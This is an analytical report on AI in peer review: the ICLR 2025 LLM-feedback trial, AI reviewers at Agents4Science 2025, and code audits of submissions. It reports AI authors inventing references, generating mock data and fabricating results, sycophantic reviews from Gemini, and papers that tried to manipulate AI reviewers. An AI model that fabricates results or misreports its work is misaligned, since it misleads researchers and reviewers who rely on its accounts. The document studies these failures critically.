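Reviewers revised 26.6% of the reviews that received feedback (5,031 of 18,946), compared with 9.4% of those in the control group (2,103). Thakkar and colleagues did not count tiny edits, and counted a control review as revised only if the reviewer changed it at least an hour after submission, to match the delay before feedback arrived.

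The gap of 17 percentage points is not purely an effect of random assignment, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that the agent judged good enough already. The reviewers who wrote them might have been more or less likely than average to revise without prompting. Dividing the 5,031 revisions by the whole feedback group gives 22.4%. This is a minimum, because some reviewers in that group who got no feedback must also have revised. If they did so at the control group's rate, the figure would be about 24%, and the gap about 14 or 15 points. The feedback clearly caused many reviewers to revise, though somewhat fewer than the published comparison implies. If the researchers had also run the agent on the control reviews without sending the results, they could have compared only the reviews in each group that it chose to comment on.

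The trial may also understate the effect because ICLR reviewers usually handle several papers, so one person could receive feedback on one review and write another for the control group. Anyone who learned from the feedback to be more specific would have improved both reviews.

### What they added

In the randomised comparison, reviews in the feedback group grew by 21 words on average before the rebuttal, and those in the control group by 7. Thakkar and colleagues call this a 200% increase in review length, but the 200% is the increase in growth. The extra 14 words add a few percent to a review of a few hundred words.

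The abstract emphasises a larger number, an average increase of 80 words among reviewers who revised after receiving feedback. That number doesn't measure how much the feedback added, because people who revise without feedback also add text. Control reviewers added 7 words on average. If those who didn't revise added about 2 words, as reviewers who ignored their feedback did, then those who did revise must have added about 55 each. On this rough estimate, the feedback worked mainly by getting more people to revise, and only partly by making each revision longer.

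Thakkar and colleagues also found that reviewers adopted 12,222 of the agent's 69,836 suggestions, or 17.5% (the preprint gives 17.7%). Reviewers who revised their reviews adopted about two-thirds of the suggestions they received, and most other reviewers changed nothing. The adoption rate varied little by type of suggestion, from 14% for comments on figures and formatting to 18% for requests for more analyses or references.

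Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had also written the suggestions, counted how many were adopted. The researchers checked it against their own labels for 222 suggestions and found 15 disagreements. In 13 of these, the model had counted an adoption and the human labeller had not. On review, the researchers judged that the model had been right in 10 of the 15 cases and that the other five were matters of opinion. Rechecking only the disagreements tends to make the model look more accurate, because it misses any mistakes that both made. But even if the original human labels were all correct, the model would have overcounted by only about 8%, and the total would fall to roughly 11,300. The count is therefore probably about right, but its meaning is less certain because a pasted sentence and a thoughtful rewrite both count as one adoption.

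### Whether the revised reviews were better

Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews before and after revision, without knowing which version was which, and preferred the revised one 89 times. This is the most direct evidence that the feedback improved reviews, but Thakkar and colleagues sampled only reviews whose reviewers had adopted at least two of three suggestions or three of four. Reviewers adopted at least one suggestion in fewer than a quarter of the reviews that received feedback.

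The organisers' summary omits this condition. Zou and Thakkar (2025), in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say that researchers in the blind test found the feedback improved review quality in 89% of cases, which a reader could easily take to mean 89% of all reviews that received feedback.

The comparison also lacks a control, because the judges did not compare unprompted revisions with their originals. Reviewers who return to a review and add detail on their own will probably improve it too. Length is another problem. Thakkar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people evaluating peer reviews were highly susceptible to length bias. Hiding which version is the revised one doesn't remove that bias when the revised one is usually longer.

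A later trial found a similar link between length and perceived quality. For *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) worked with the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which randomly assigned some of its 2026 reviewers to one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing text but not for judging the work. Reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer, and area chairs rated them slightly better, by 0.08 on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The extra length explained part of that difference. The policies had almost no effect on paper scores or decisions.

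### Rebuttals, scores and acceptance

Authors wrote 6% longer rebuttals to reviews in the feedback group. Reviewers' replies to those rebuttals were 5.5% longer, a difference of six words. Both comparisons were randomised and the differences are unlikely to be chance, so the feedback led to slightly longer discussions.

Thakkar and colleagues interpret the longer discussions as a sign of greater engagement, and conclude that authors and reviewers were also more satisfied. Engagement is a reasonable guess, but authors might also have written more because reviewers made more requests, some of which the AI had suggested. The preprint reports no measure of satisfaction. Zou (2024) announced the trial in *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* and promised an anonymous survey of authors, reviewers and area chairs after decisions were out, but the preprint includes no results from one.

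The feedback didn't affect average scores compared with the control group. It increased the share of reviewers who changed a score before the rebuttal from 7.5% to 8.1%, a difference just large enough to be statistically significant.

The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review in the feedback group and 30.8% of papers with no such reviews. The difference is not statistically significant, which Zou and Thakkar say is consistent with their aim of improving discussion without arguing for or against a paper. But given the group sizes, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.8 points either way, so the feedback could have slightly lowered the acceptance rate or raised it by as much as three points. At a conference of this size, three points is about 350 papers.

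The design allowed a sharper test, because any effect on acceptance should be larger for papers with feedback on all their reviews than for papers with feedback on half. The preprint combines these two groups and doesn't give their acceptance rates separately.

### What reviewers thought of it

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026), a team from University College London, surveyed 51 ICLR 2025 reviewers who had used the AI feedback agent and interviewed nine of them for *What Happens When Reviewers Receive AI Feedback in Their Reviews?* The team had no part in building the agent.

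On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral, the reviewers rated the feedback as somewhat relevant (4.51) and were mildly willing to use such a tool again (4.49). The ratings for usefulness (4.24) and for constructive feedback (3.88) were not distinguishable from neutral. More than half said they had revised their reviews, about twice the rate in the trial, so people who had taken the feedback seriously were probably more likely to answer the survey. Most were fairly junior, and only five of the 51 were doctoral-level researchers.

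Reviewers who revised their reviews mostly added explanations or reworded unclear passages. One interviewee estimated that a 200-word comment had grown to 250 words, which helped polish the review, but didn't find the tool very useful. Others called the suggestions generic. They had been told to be more detailed and wanted to know how. One reviewer had asked for an additional experiment, and the agent advised also asking the authors why they hadn't done it.

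More experienced reviewers were less likely to revise. The correlation is modest (−0.30) and comes from a small sample, but the interviews give some reason to think it might be real. Several reviewers felt their work was over once they had submitted, and they hadn't asked for criticism. They said clear wording was the easy part of reviewing, and they would have preferred help finding related work or understanding a paper outside their field.

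Chen and colleagues conclude that the tool could make reviews clearer even if reviewers did not find it valuable, and they question whether longer reviews are better. An author may see an extra paragraph as a sign of care when the reviewer considers it padding. The trial did not measure how much extra time the revisions took.

### Errors in the papers themselves

The trial measured the length of reviews, the number of suggestions reviewers adopted and preferences between two versions of a review. It did not count how many errors reviewers caught. These measures describe the review, but they don't show whether the paper's results were sound, or whether the reviewer noticed if they weren't.

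The agent was unlikely to help with this directly because its instructions limited it to improving criticisms the reviewer had already made. The actors ignored anything the reviewer wrote about a paper's strengths, and the critic could add a new point only if the earlier drafts had obviously missed something important. So if a reviewer praised an impressive result that was really due to a coding error, the agent would not have commented on it.

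The feedback could have indirectly helped reviewers find errors. A reviewer who has to justify a vague doubt may go back to the paper and find a real problem, or find that the doubt was unfounded. Among reviewers who received feedback, those who revised their reviews were more likely than the others to lower their soundness score and raise their confidence score, as one would expect if they had reread the paper. But they chose to revise, and reviewers who reread papers carefully may be the kind who revise anyway. To find out whether the feedback helped, specialists would have to look for errors in a sample of the papers and count how many were mentioned in the reviews from each group in the trial.

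The trial also provides very little evidence about whether an AI can judge a paper. The agent had to understand a paper to tell a reviewer that it already answered their question, but it gave this kind of feedback least often, and the researchers did not publish a separate accuracy figure for it. The other kinds of feedback did not require judging the paper, since an AI can notice that "the novelty is limited" needs a reason without knowing whether the claim is true.

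### What happened to the agent afterwards

Thakkar and colleagues released the agent's code and expected it to run at future conferences. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published a journal version in 2026 as *A large-scale randomized study of large language model feedback in peer review*. Kim and colleagues, who cite that version, give the same 27% revision rate as the preprint.

There is no published record of another conference using the agent in 2026, although one could have done so without announcing it. Kim and colleagues mention it only in connection with ICLR 2025 in their survey of review policies and pilots. ICLR (2026) doesn't mention it in its account of the following year's review process, which received over 76,000 reviews. By then the organisers were more worried about reviewers who had a language model do the whole review. They ran two detectors on every review and alerted the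 area chairs when both classified it as entirely AI-written.

Other venues have tried different kinds of AI help. NeurIPS 2026 is running a trial in which volunteers review without assistance, with a language model they can use freely, or with one that follows a set structure. Several venues have AI review the papers themselves. AAAI-26, a general AI conference, gave its human reviewers full AI reviews alongside their own, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* is introducing an AI reviewer to check whether submissions are technically sound. EMNLP 2026, a conference on language processing, is testing several AI reviewers but shows their reviews only to the authors, after the authors have responded to the human ones.

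## Agents4Science 2025: AI reviewers score AI-written papers

James Zou and Nitya Thakkar, who worked on the ICLR trial, also helped run Agents4Science (the Open Conference of AI Agents for Science), held online on 22 October 2025. Every paper had to have an AI as its first author, and three AI reviewers scored every complete submission. Human experts also scored 79 of the papers, whereas The AI Scientist, which had earlier used an AI reviewer to grade AI-written papers, had blind human scores for only three.

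### The rules for authors

Zou, Thakkar, Owen Queen and Eric Sun, all of Stanford University, chaired the conference with Federico Bianchi of Together AI, which rents out computing power for AI models. They explain in Agents4Science's *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) that they organized it because almost all journals and conferences refuse to list an AI as an author, which encourages researchers to hide or play down the AI's contribution. By requiring an AI author, they could ask openly who had done what.

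In answers to authors' questions, the Agents4Science organisers compared the AI's role to a sole first author's. The AI was supposed to do the coding, figures and writing, while people could suggest ideas, check its output and sign as co-authors. Authors could use any model and write about any field of science, but could not submit papers that relied heavily on laboratory experiments done by people. Papers went through one round of review, and authors could not respond to mistaken criticism as they could at ICLR. The organisers made all the submissions and reviews public.

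Authors also had to disclose how much of the work AI had done at four stages: developing the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the data, and writing the paper. They chose one of four categories for each stage. In category A, people did at least 95% of the work, and in B they did between half and 95%. In C, AI did between half and 95% of the work, and in D it did at least 95%.

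Authors could also describe what had gone wrong with their models, and many did. Bianchi and colleagues found that common complaints included models inventing references, writing faulty code, and claiming that weak results were significant. The last is a particular problem for a reviewer that judges a paper by its text.

### From 315 submissions to 48 papers

| Stage | Papers remaining | Who decided |
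|---|---|---|
| Submitted | 315 | |
| Complete | 253 | The organisers, who rejected 62 incomplete papers |
| Average AI score of 4.0 or more | 79 | GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Accepted | 48 | The organisers, using both AI and human reviews |

The three AI reviewers came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each scored all 253 complete papers separately on the NeurIPS scale of 1 to 6, and a paper went forward if its three scores averaged at least 4.0. The organisers then asked a human expert to review each of the 79 remaining papers, using the same guidelines but without seeing the AI reviews. The organisers chose the accepted papers after reading both sets of reviews. The submission deadline was 15 September, and the organisers released decisions on 5 October. Other programs checked references, audited code and looked for attempts to manipulate the reviewers. Two papers contained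 such attempts, and the conference accepted neither.

The AI reviewers could reject papers on their own but not accept them. They turned down 174 papers, or 69% of the complete submissions, without a human expert reading any of them. The organisers then rejected 31 of the 79 papers that the AI reviewers had passed. This is a sensible way to use a reviewer like the Automated Reviewer, whose rejections of ICLR papers were more reliable than its acceptances. It is hard to tell whether these three reviewers were also more reliable when rejecting papers, because nobody checked their rejections.

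### How the organisers tuned the reviewers

All three models received the same instructions, based on the NeurIPS 2025 reviewer guidelines. Bianchi and colleagues collected anonymised papers from ICLR 2022 and ICLR 2025, with their human scores and the conference's decisions. Using these, they repeatedly revised the instructions to raise the correlation between the models' scores and the average human score.

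This procedure could not correct for leniency because correlation does not measure it. Instructions that made a model score every paper two points too high would have looked as good to the organisers as instructions that made it score like a human. ICLR also scores papers out of 10, so its scores were not directly comparable with Agents4Science's scale of 1 to 6. The organisers gave all three models the same instructions, so they could not correct a habit that only one model had.

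The tuning papers also differed from the ones the models later reviewed, since they were about machine learning and presumably nearly all written by people. AI and machine learning made up 64.3% of the complete submissions to Agents4Science. The other 90 or so papers included 15 in mathematics and 10 in physics, along with some in biology, medicine, astronomy and economics. A reviewer tuned on ICLR papers has learned what satisfies machine-learning researchers, who usually want to see a method beat its rivals on standard datasets. That is little help in judging a mathematical proof, or one of the conference's three top papers, a study of how a change in towing fees affected poor car owners in San Francisco.

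Bianchi and colleagues do not report how high the correlation rose, or whether they tested the final instructions on papers they hadn't used for tuning. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025), by a team that submitted papers to the conference, says that the organisers used sample reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025 for the tuning. The organisers themselves give the years as 2022 and 2025, which is probably right.

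### The scores

| AI reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Mean absolute difference from the human expert, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

The three models' scores differed widely. GPT-5's average was close to 2, a reject, while Gemini's was above 4, on the accepting side of the scale. Gemini's average was also above the conference's acceptance cut-off, so a typical paper would have been accepted if Gemini had been the only reviewer.

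David Powers, a computer scientist at Flinders University in Australia, attended the conference and saw the organisers' charts. In Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* (2025), a collection of scientists' responses, he said that Gemini was prone to "grade inflation" and gave the vast majority of papers 6 out of 6. That can't be true of the full set of 253 papers, because Gemini's average score of 4.23 means that at most 65% of them received a 6, even if all the others received a 1. It could well be true of the 79 papers that passed.

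The models agreed better on which papers were stronger, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of them. There is no obvious human figure to compare this with. Two human reviewers of the same ICLR 2022 paper had a correlation of only 0.14, according to the builders of The AI Scientist, but Cortes and Lawrence's model of the 2014 NeurIPS scores implies about 0.46 (1.28 divided by the total variance of 2.79). Agreement also depends on the mix of papers. If a conference receives some obviously poor papers, reviewers who can recognise them will have a fairly high correlation even if they disagree about the rest. The models' agreement may also come from shared habits, so three models give fewer than three independent opinions. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* found that pairs of AI reviewers overlapped in 21.0% of their criticisms, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans.

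Bianchi and colleagues describe GPT-5 and Claude as the models most aligned with the human experts because their scores were about one point away on average, but a difference of one point is easy to achieve on this scale. If the human scores for four papers were 2, 3, 4 and 5, a reviewer that gave every paper a 3 without reading it would be 1.0 points away on average, which is better than Claude's 1.09 and nearly as good as GPT-5's 0.91. Bianchi and colleagues do not report the correlation between the models' scores and the human scores on these 79 papers, which is needed to tell whether the models could distinguish the better papers from the worse ones.

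Gemini's difference of 2.73 is more informative because it is too large to come from ordinary disagreement. Gemini's highest possible score was 6, so if it never scored a paper lower than the expert did, the experts' average was at most 3.27. The three AI reviewers had given each of these papers an average of at least 4.0. The experts therefore probably thought the typical paper the AI reviewers had passed was slightly below the standard for acceptance.

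### How one lenient reviewer can carry a paper

The organisers averaged the three scores, so one very high score can outweigh two low ones. The table shows three invented papers.

| Paper | GPT-5 | Claude | Gemini | Average | Goes to a human expert | Reviewers who would accept (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4.0 | Yes | 1 of 3 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | Yes | 3 of 3 |
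| M | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3.67 | No | 2 of 3 |

GPT-5 and Claude would reject paper K, but it advances because Gemini gave it the top score. Paper M does not advance, although two of the three reviewers would accept it. A majority vote would reverse both results.

Cases like paper K were probably common. GPT-5 and Claude together gave a typical paper about 5.3 points. An average of 4.0 requires 12 points from the three reviewers, so the typical paper would have needed 6.7 from Gemini, which is more than the maximum. A paper with a 6 from Gemini needed 6 points from the other two, slightly more than their usual total. With a 4 from Gemini it needed 8, and few papers can have scored that high with the two stricter reviewers. A very high score from Gemini must therefore have been almost necessary to reach a human expert.

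Gemini's high scoring alone would not have changed the order of the papers. If it had added exactly two points to every score, the cut-off would in effect have been lower than the organisers intended.

A reviewer whose scores vary more than the others' has more influence on the ranking. If Gemini gives two papers a 2 and a 6, their averages move 1.33 points apart, while a 2 and a 4 from GPT-5 move them only 0.67 apart. Bianchi and colleagues do not say how spread out each model's scores were, but if Gemini gave half of all the papers a 6, the other half must have averaged about 2.5, and that spread would have given it more influence than either of the other models. The organisers could have prevented this by rescaling each model's scores to have the same average and spread before combining them.

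### What the reviewers wrote

The organisers' example of leniency is a review of a paper on generating human-like text. Gemini called it "a groundbreaking paper that is technically flawless, rigorously evaluated, and highly impactful". The human expert noticed that the experiments did not fully cover the three datasets, and suspected that the authors had not finished them or that "only the positive results were cherry-picked for presentation". The expert also complained that the paper gave too little detail about the study of human writing styles it relied on.

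If the expert was right that results were missing, then the paper was not rigorously evaluated, and Gemini could have found the gap in the manuscript. Bianchi and colleagues call such flattery sycophancy and say they found it especially in Gemini's reviews. They don't report how GPT-5 and Claude reviewed the paper.

The AI reviewers also caught real mistakes. One noticed that a paper gave R², the share of the variation in the data that a model explains, as 0.0148 in the text but 0.005 in a table. All three reviewers of another submission found that its abstract did not match the rest of the paper. One of them pointed out that the paper named two different genes as its best indicator of a disease's likely course, and that some numbers in the figure captions were impossible. In a third case, an AI reviewer and a human expert independently criticized a study of two overlapping transport lines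 at off-peak times as too narrow.

In the first two cases the reviewer could find the mistake by comparing one part of the manuscript with another. Human reviewers often skip this useful check, but it doesn't help with a mistake that the manuscript repeats consistently, such as a result that comes from a bug in the code. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports that when AI agents ran their own journal, executing the code and data exposed flaws that AI reviewers had missed in the text. The organisers of Agents4Science chose their examples to illustrate what the reviewers could do, and nobody knows how many mistakes the 253 papers contained, so the examples show that AI reviewers can catch errors of this kind but not how often they do.

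Jr. AI Scientist is a system that takes a published machine-learning paper, chosen by people, and tries to improve on its method. Its builders submitted papers based on three such studies, and the conference rejected them. The builders report that the AI reviewers found the papers technically sound and clearly presented, but said that the improvements were small, the ideas were only moderately new, the experiments didn't compare the method with enough others, and the theoretical justification was shallow. The builders agreed with all four criticisms.

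When authors agree with the reviews that rejected them, that is good evidence that the reviews were reasonable, especially if the authors know the code. But these four criticisms would fit a large share of the papers submitted to any machine-learning conference. The builders' reply to the fourth criticism also revealed a more specific weakness. Their system edits its code repeatedly until it beats the original method, so some of its successes may be due to chance and might not carry over to other data. In the builders' summary, the reviewers asked for more theory but did not identify this problem.

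The builders of Jr. AI Scientist also tested whether papers with higher scores are more truthful. They used a different AI reviewer, DeepReviewer, to score 18 papers written by the system. For one of the three starting studies, they chose the best paper by hand, checking its text, results and code. DeepReviewer gave that paper a 6 and two others 6.25 and 6.50. When the builders read those two closely, they found more invented numbers and claims than in the one they had chosen. Two papers are too few to show that invention raises scores, but they illustrate how a reviewer that reads only the text can give a higher score to a paper with more invented content.

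### What the human reviews leave open

The human experts saw only papers with an average AI score of at least 4.0, so the conference has no human evaluations of the 174 papers that the AI reviewers turned down. Readers can't tell from the published scores how many of those papers deserved a place, so the AI reviewers' false rejection rate can't be calculated.

The organisers could easily have estimated how many good papers the AI reviewers had rejected by also sending the experts 30 randomly chosen papers from the rejected 174. If none of the 30 had been good, the share of good papers among the 174 would probably have been below 10%. Mixing these papers in with the others would also have kept the experts from knowing which papers the AI reviewers had liked. Instead, the experts could tell from the conference's public rules that any paper they received had already scored well, which may have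 made them more generous or more suspicious.

Choosing papers by their AI scores also exaggerates how lenient the AI reviewers were. Each score is partly luck, and papers that reached 4.0 are more likely to have been lucky, so a second set of scores would tend to be lower, probably even from the same three models. Some of the gap between the AI average of at least 4.0 and the experts' probable average of 3.27 or less would therefore exist even if the AI reviewers had no bias. This effect can't explain Gemini's difference of 2.73, which is about three times as large as GPT-5's on the same papers.

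Each paper also had only one human expert. About half of the variation in NeurIPS reviewers' scores came from individual opinion, so one expert's score is an unreliable guide to what experts in general would think, and some of the difference between GPT-5 and the experts must come from randomness in the experts' own scores. The organisers would have needed at least two experts per paper to measure how much human scores usually differ and tell whether 0.91 is better or worse than human.

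The organisers combined the AI and human reviews when they made their decisions, so the 31 papers rejected at the last stage were not necessarily ones that the human experts rejected. A paper might have failed because the expert disliked it, because GPT-5 did, or because the organisers ranked others higher. Counting these 31 as false acceptances would give a rate of 39% among the papers passed, but that number would partly measure the AI reviewers against themselves. The expert scores are a cleaner basis for comparison, and Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* lists them publicly beside the AI scores.

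### Papers that were almost entirely the AI's work

In 23.3% of the complete submissions, authors reported that AI had done at least 95% of the work (category D) in all four stages of the research. Among accepted papers the figure was 14.9%. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve more human input.

The difference is based on few papers. About 59 submissions were in this group and 7 were accepted, a rate of about 12%, compared with about 21% for all other submissions. (The 14.9% matches 7 out of 47, so one of the 48 accepted papers seems to be missing from the count.) A gap this large would arise by chance more than one time in ten. AI did more than half of the work at every stage in 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers, so there was hardly any gap on this broader measure.

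If human involvement did help, it isn't clear whether the AI reviewers or the human experts and organisers noticed the difference. The AI reviewers might have given the fully AI-driven papers lower scores, which would suggest that they can recognise weak AI-written work. Or they might have passed those papers at the usual rate, leaving people to recognise and reject the weak ones. The published percentages compare only the first and last stages, so they don't show which happened.

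The disclosures also depend on the authors' honesty and memory. Andrew Lensen, who directs the AI programme at Victoria University of Wellington, looked at some of the accepted papers for Science Media Centre's *First-ever research conference led by AI*. In some, he said, the authors stated that AI had only helped to design experiments and check grammar, although the rules required it to be the main contributor. He called this "a bit disingenuous" and worried that it would make AI agents look more impressive than they are. Such papers also make the conference a less pure test of AI reviewers on AI-written work.

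The AI reviewers and AI authors also often came from the same companies. Authors used OpenAI's GPT models in 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude in 33.3% each. A model might give higher scores to text that resembles its own, or detect its own patterns more easily than another model's. Bianchi and colleagues do not break down the scores by the model that wrote each paper, which would be the obvious way to check for either effect.

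### Objections and the organisers' reply

Several scientists doubted that AI reviewers could recognise original work. Karin Verspoor, dean of computing technologies at RMIT University in Melbourne, told Scimex that replacing human reviewers seemed "hugely problematic". She argued that science advances at the edge of what people know, where language models are least reliable because they learn statistical patterns from existing text. Armin Chitizadeh, who researches AI ethics at the University of Sydney, had the same worry before the conference and added that AI reviewers might undervalue unusual writing styles. After attending, he said the reviewers had often overlooked a paper's core ideas and concentrated on its surface.

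If Verspoor and Chitizadeh are right, the damage would mostly be among the 174 papers that no human expert read, and the conference can't confirm or refute their claim. The experts did see AI reviewers make the opposite mistake of passing sound papers that don't matter. Risa Wechsler, a Stanford astrophysicist who advised the conference and reviewed some of its papers, told Science News that the papers she reviewed were technically correct, "but they were neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents’ ability to do science*, 2025). Experts reviewed only papers that had passed the cut-off, so AI reviewers had presumably given each of hers an average of 4.0 or more. She also warned that AI's technical skill can hide poor scientific judgement.

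Other experts were more impressed. An economics professor who reviewed a study of AI agents in a simulated job market said it was really interesting and its results were well supported. The study became one of the top three papers, and Powers thought it deserved the award regardless of how much AI had contributed. Its authors attributed most of the work at every stage to AI, so the AI reviewers passed at least one largely AI-made paper that specialists valued.

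James Evans, a computational social scientist at the University of Chicago, raised a different problem. Smithsonian magazine's *A New Conference Presented Scientific Papers Written and Reviewed by A.I* quotes his view that many language models are too agreeable to produce the conflict and variety of opinion that pathbreaking research needs. Gemini's scores support the claim that models are too agreeable, but GPT-5 was harsh, giving papers an average score of 2.30. A harsh reviewer can still hold conventional opinions, so Evans's point about variety of opinion may apply to both models.

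Raffaele Ciriello, who studies information systems at the University of Sydney, told Scimex that the conference was at best an amusing curiosity, and that "no human should mistake this for scholarship". In his view, research is a human conversation that depends on interpretation and judgement, so a language model cannot be a reviewer however good its output looks. Better scores would not answer that objection. Daswin De Silva of La Trobe University in Melbourne thought the exercise belonged inside a human-led conference as a demonstration. He also argued that AI is too flawed to review research without people, so his objection depends partly on the scores.

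The organisers had expected AI authors to make errors that AI reviewers would miss, and they invited other scientists to look for them in the public record. Asked whether AI was good enough to do science and review papers, they said they didn't know, which was why they were holding the conference as a "transparent sandbox". They wanted to learn whether the results were real innovations or "instructive failures". They gave one of the three top awards to a study of whether an AI agent could fool AI reviewers with bad papers.

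This is a good answer to people who thought the conference was promoting AI reviewers. Ali Knott, a professor of AI at Victoria University of Wellington, told the Science Media Centre that evaluating AI authors and reviewers was fine, but that it would be a misconception to see the event as a substantive research conference. He had helped write New Zealand guidelines under which AI systems can't be authors, and thought the conference would break them if it claimed to present real research. The awards, talks and list of accepted papers make that misconception fairly likely.

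The reply is weaker as a defence of the experiment itself. A sandbox for studying failures needs a way to detect them, but the organisers built in only one independent check, a single expert's opinion on papers that had already passed. Publishing everything partly makes up for this, because others can do the missing checks, and researchers have since compared some submissions with their code. But the 174 rejected papers will have no expert reviews unless someone commissions them.

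According to Smithsonian magazine, Matthew Gombolay, a computer scientist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, suggested a better experiment, in which an existing conference would randomly assign papers to human or AI review and then see which group produced more breakthroughs. Counting breakthroughs would remove the need to treat human opinion as the correct answer, but they are rare and take years to recognise. A conference that accepts 48 papers would not produce enough of them for a comparison, though one of ICLR's size might.

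CAISc's *Conference For AI Scientists* (2026) describes an online event inspired by Agents4Science and planned for July 2026 by the Indian research group Lossfunk and the university BITS Pilani. For open-ended research it keeps the same order, with AI reviewers first and people afterwards. It adds a separate track for problems whose solutions a computer can verify, where authors have to submit the solution in a checkable form along with the paper. A reviewer's leniency matters less in that track because a program can establish whether the main result is correct.

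## Papers checked against their code: what the Agents4Science reviews missed

The AI reviewers at Agents4Science judged papers mainly by their text. Many authors also submitted code, so other people could check whether the experiments were run as described. The organisers ran some checks, and another team later compared 54 submissions with their code. In 38 of them, the team found results that the code contradicted. The AI reviews had raised concerns about fewer than one in seven of those results.

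### Why a careful reader can't tell

One submission reported in a table that its method completed a task in 85.5% of attempts, plus or minus 4.5 points. *FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues) traced the number to the evaluation script, which added random noise to a fixed success rate of 0.85. The result therefore did not depend on whether the method ever completed the task.

A real experiment could have produced the same table, including the margin of error, so comparing the table with the rest of the manuscript would not have exposed it.

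More careful reading would not solve this problem, because the reviewer lacks evidence. Reading a paper should make a reviewer more confident that its results are real only if the text would be more likely with real results than with invented ones. Suppose 3 in 10 papers contain invented results, and authors write up real and invented results equally well. Even after the most thorough reading possible, the reviewer should still think there is a 3 in 10 chance that a given paper's results are invented.

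Human reviewers have the same problem, but human authors usually have to invent results on purpose and risk their careers. An AI author can invent them in the course of finishing the job. Chen and colleagues found that when AI research systems could not locate the data an experiment needed, they tended to generate mock data and carry on.

### The reference checker

Invented references are the easiest fabrications to check because doing so doesn't require the paper's code. The Agents4Science organisers used a program that extracted the title and other details of every reference in every submission and searched the web for a match. It flagged references without a match as possible hallucinations and posted a notice with a sample of them on the paper's public review page.

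Bianchi and colleagues estimate that about 44% of the complete submissions (111 of 253) had no invented references. The program flagged at least one reference in each of the other 142.

Some of those flags were probably mistakes, since a web search can miss an obscure book or a slightly garbled title. If the program wrongly flagged just 1% of genuine references, it would flag about a quarter of papers with 30 references, all of them genuine. Bianchi and colleagues do not report its false alarm rate. But disclosures from the submitting teams suggest that much of the problem was real. One team wrote that a high proportion of its model's references were "hallucinated or only loosely related".

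The checker could not catch the loosely related references, because they exist. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* describes this kind of error in later papers by Jr. AI Scientist, the system whose three papers the conference rejected. None of the later papers cited a work that did not exist, but some cited real works where they were irrelevant. The report attributes this to the way the system searched for new references, because it read only abstracts and summaries, which often gave too little detail to show what a paper could support.

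### The organisers' code audits

The organisers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, audit the code that authors submitted. Agents4Science publishes the results alongside each paper's review scores, and the full report where available. The reports cover whether the code is complete, whether it computes the results or has them hard-coded, whether it matches the method in the paper, and whether others could run it. Each ends with a level of risk or concern.

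Agents4Science's *Audit Summary* for submission 53, a study of how simulated people respond to corrections of misinformation, rates the paper low risk. The agent matched the paper's main statistics to the outputs stored with the code. It also found that all 40 simulated people in each of two groups had given exactly the same final answer, which it called statistically unusual but probably a real effect. The paper also reported how well its coders agreed when sorting the written answers by theme, but nothing in the code could have produced that number.

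Submission 197, on groups of AI agents that build software tools, received a medium rating. According to its *Code Audit Report* (2024), the program closely matched the paper's formulas and settings. But the folder meant for the raw results contained only web pages listing file names, so the auditing agent could not trace any of the reported scores. The agent also could not run the program, which needs paid access to OpenAI's models.

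The *Code Audit Report* (2024) on submission 157 reports medium-high concern about a case study of one collaboration between a person and an AI. The code reproduced the paper's counts exactly, including the 1,082,182 words of logs. The auditing agent's main objection was that nobody could repeat a study of a single partnership, which it described as a limitation of the method, not the code. The paper also reported percentages from an analysis of online comments, but the submission included no code for it.

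Submissions 53 and 157 both reported numbers that no code supported, but one received a low rating and the other a medium-high one. The ratings seem to measure how hard a paper would be to reproduce, mixed with some of the agent's views on research design, and don't show how likely the results are to be false. The agent also seems to have worked mostly by reading. It ended its report on submission 53 by recommending that reviewers run the program from start to finish, which it expected to work.

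The audits contain at least one clear false alarm. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025) on submission 284 lists the model name "gpt-5" as a critical red flag, claiming that no such model exists. GPT-5 was one of the conference's own three reviewers. The audit agent also flagged o4-mini, the model behind the current Automated Reviewer, as doubtful. It relied on information "as of January 2025", and OpenAI released both models later that year, so a quick web search would have corrected the error.

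The agent was also unreliable about dates. The reports on submissions 157 and 197 are dated 2024, although submission 157 analyses logs from the summer of 2025. If the days and months are right, the reports on 157 and 284 were written in mid-October, more than a week after the organisers announced their decisions, and could not have affected which papers were accepted.

### How FabScore checks a paper

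Chen and colleagues built a stricter test, FabScore, which gives a verdict on each result instead of one on the whole paper. It also uses Claude Code, running on the model Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent starts by listing the numbers in the paper's tables and results section, along with its figures, and treats each as a separate claim. It then reads the code, data and stored logs for anything that supports or contradicts each claim. If reading doesn't settle a claim, the agent runs the relevant experiment. Every claim ends up with one of six verdicts:

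- *Data fabrication* means that the code uses different data from the data in the paper.
- *Experiment fabrication* means that the code carries out a different procedure from the one in the paper.
- *Result fabrication* means that the data and procedure match, but the code or its logs give a different number.
- *No code files* and *insufficient evidence* both count as unverifiable.
- *Verified* means that the code or a rerun supports the claim.

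If a claim has several of these faults, FabScore records the one that comes earliest in the experiment, so wrong data takes priority over a wrong procedure.

Reading the code is as important as running it. Rerunning the script that started from 0.85 would produce a success rate of about 85%, so a checker that only compared outputs would pass it.

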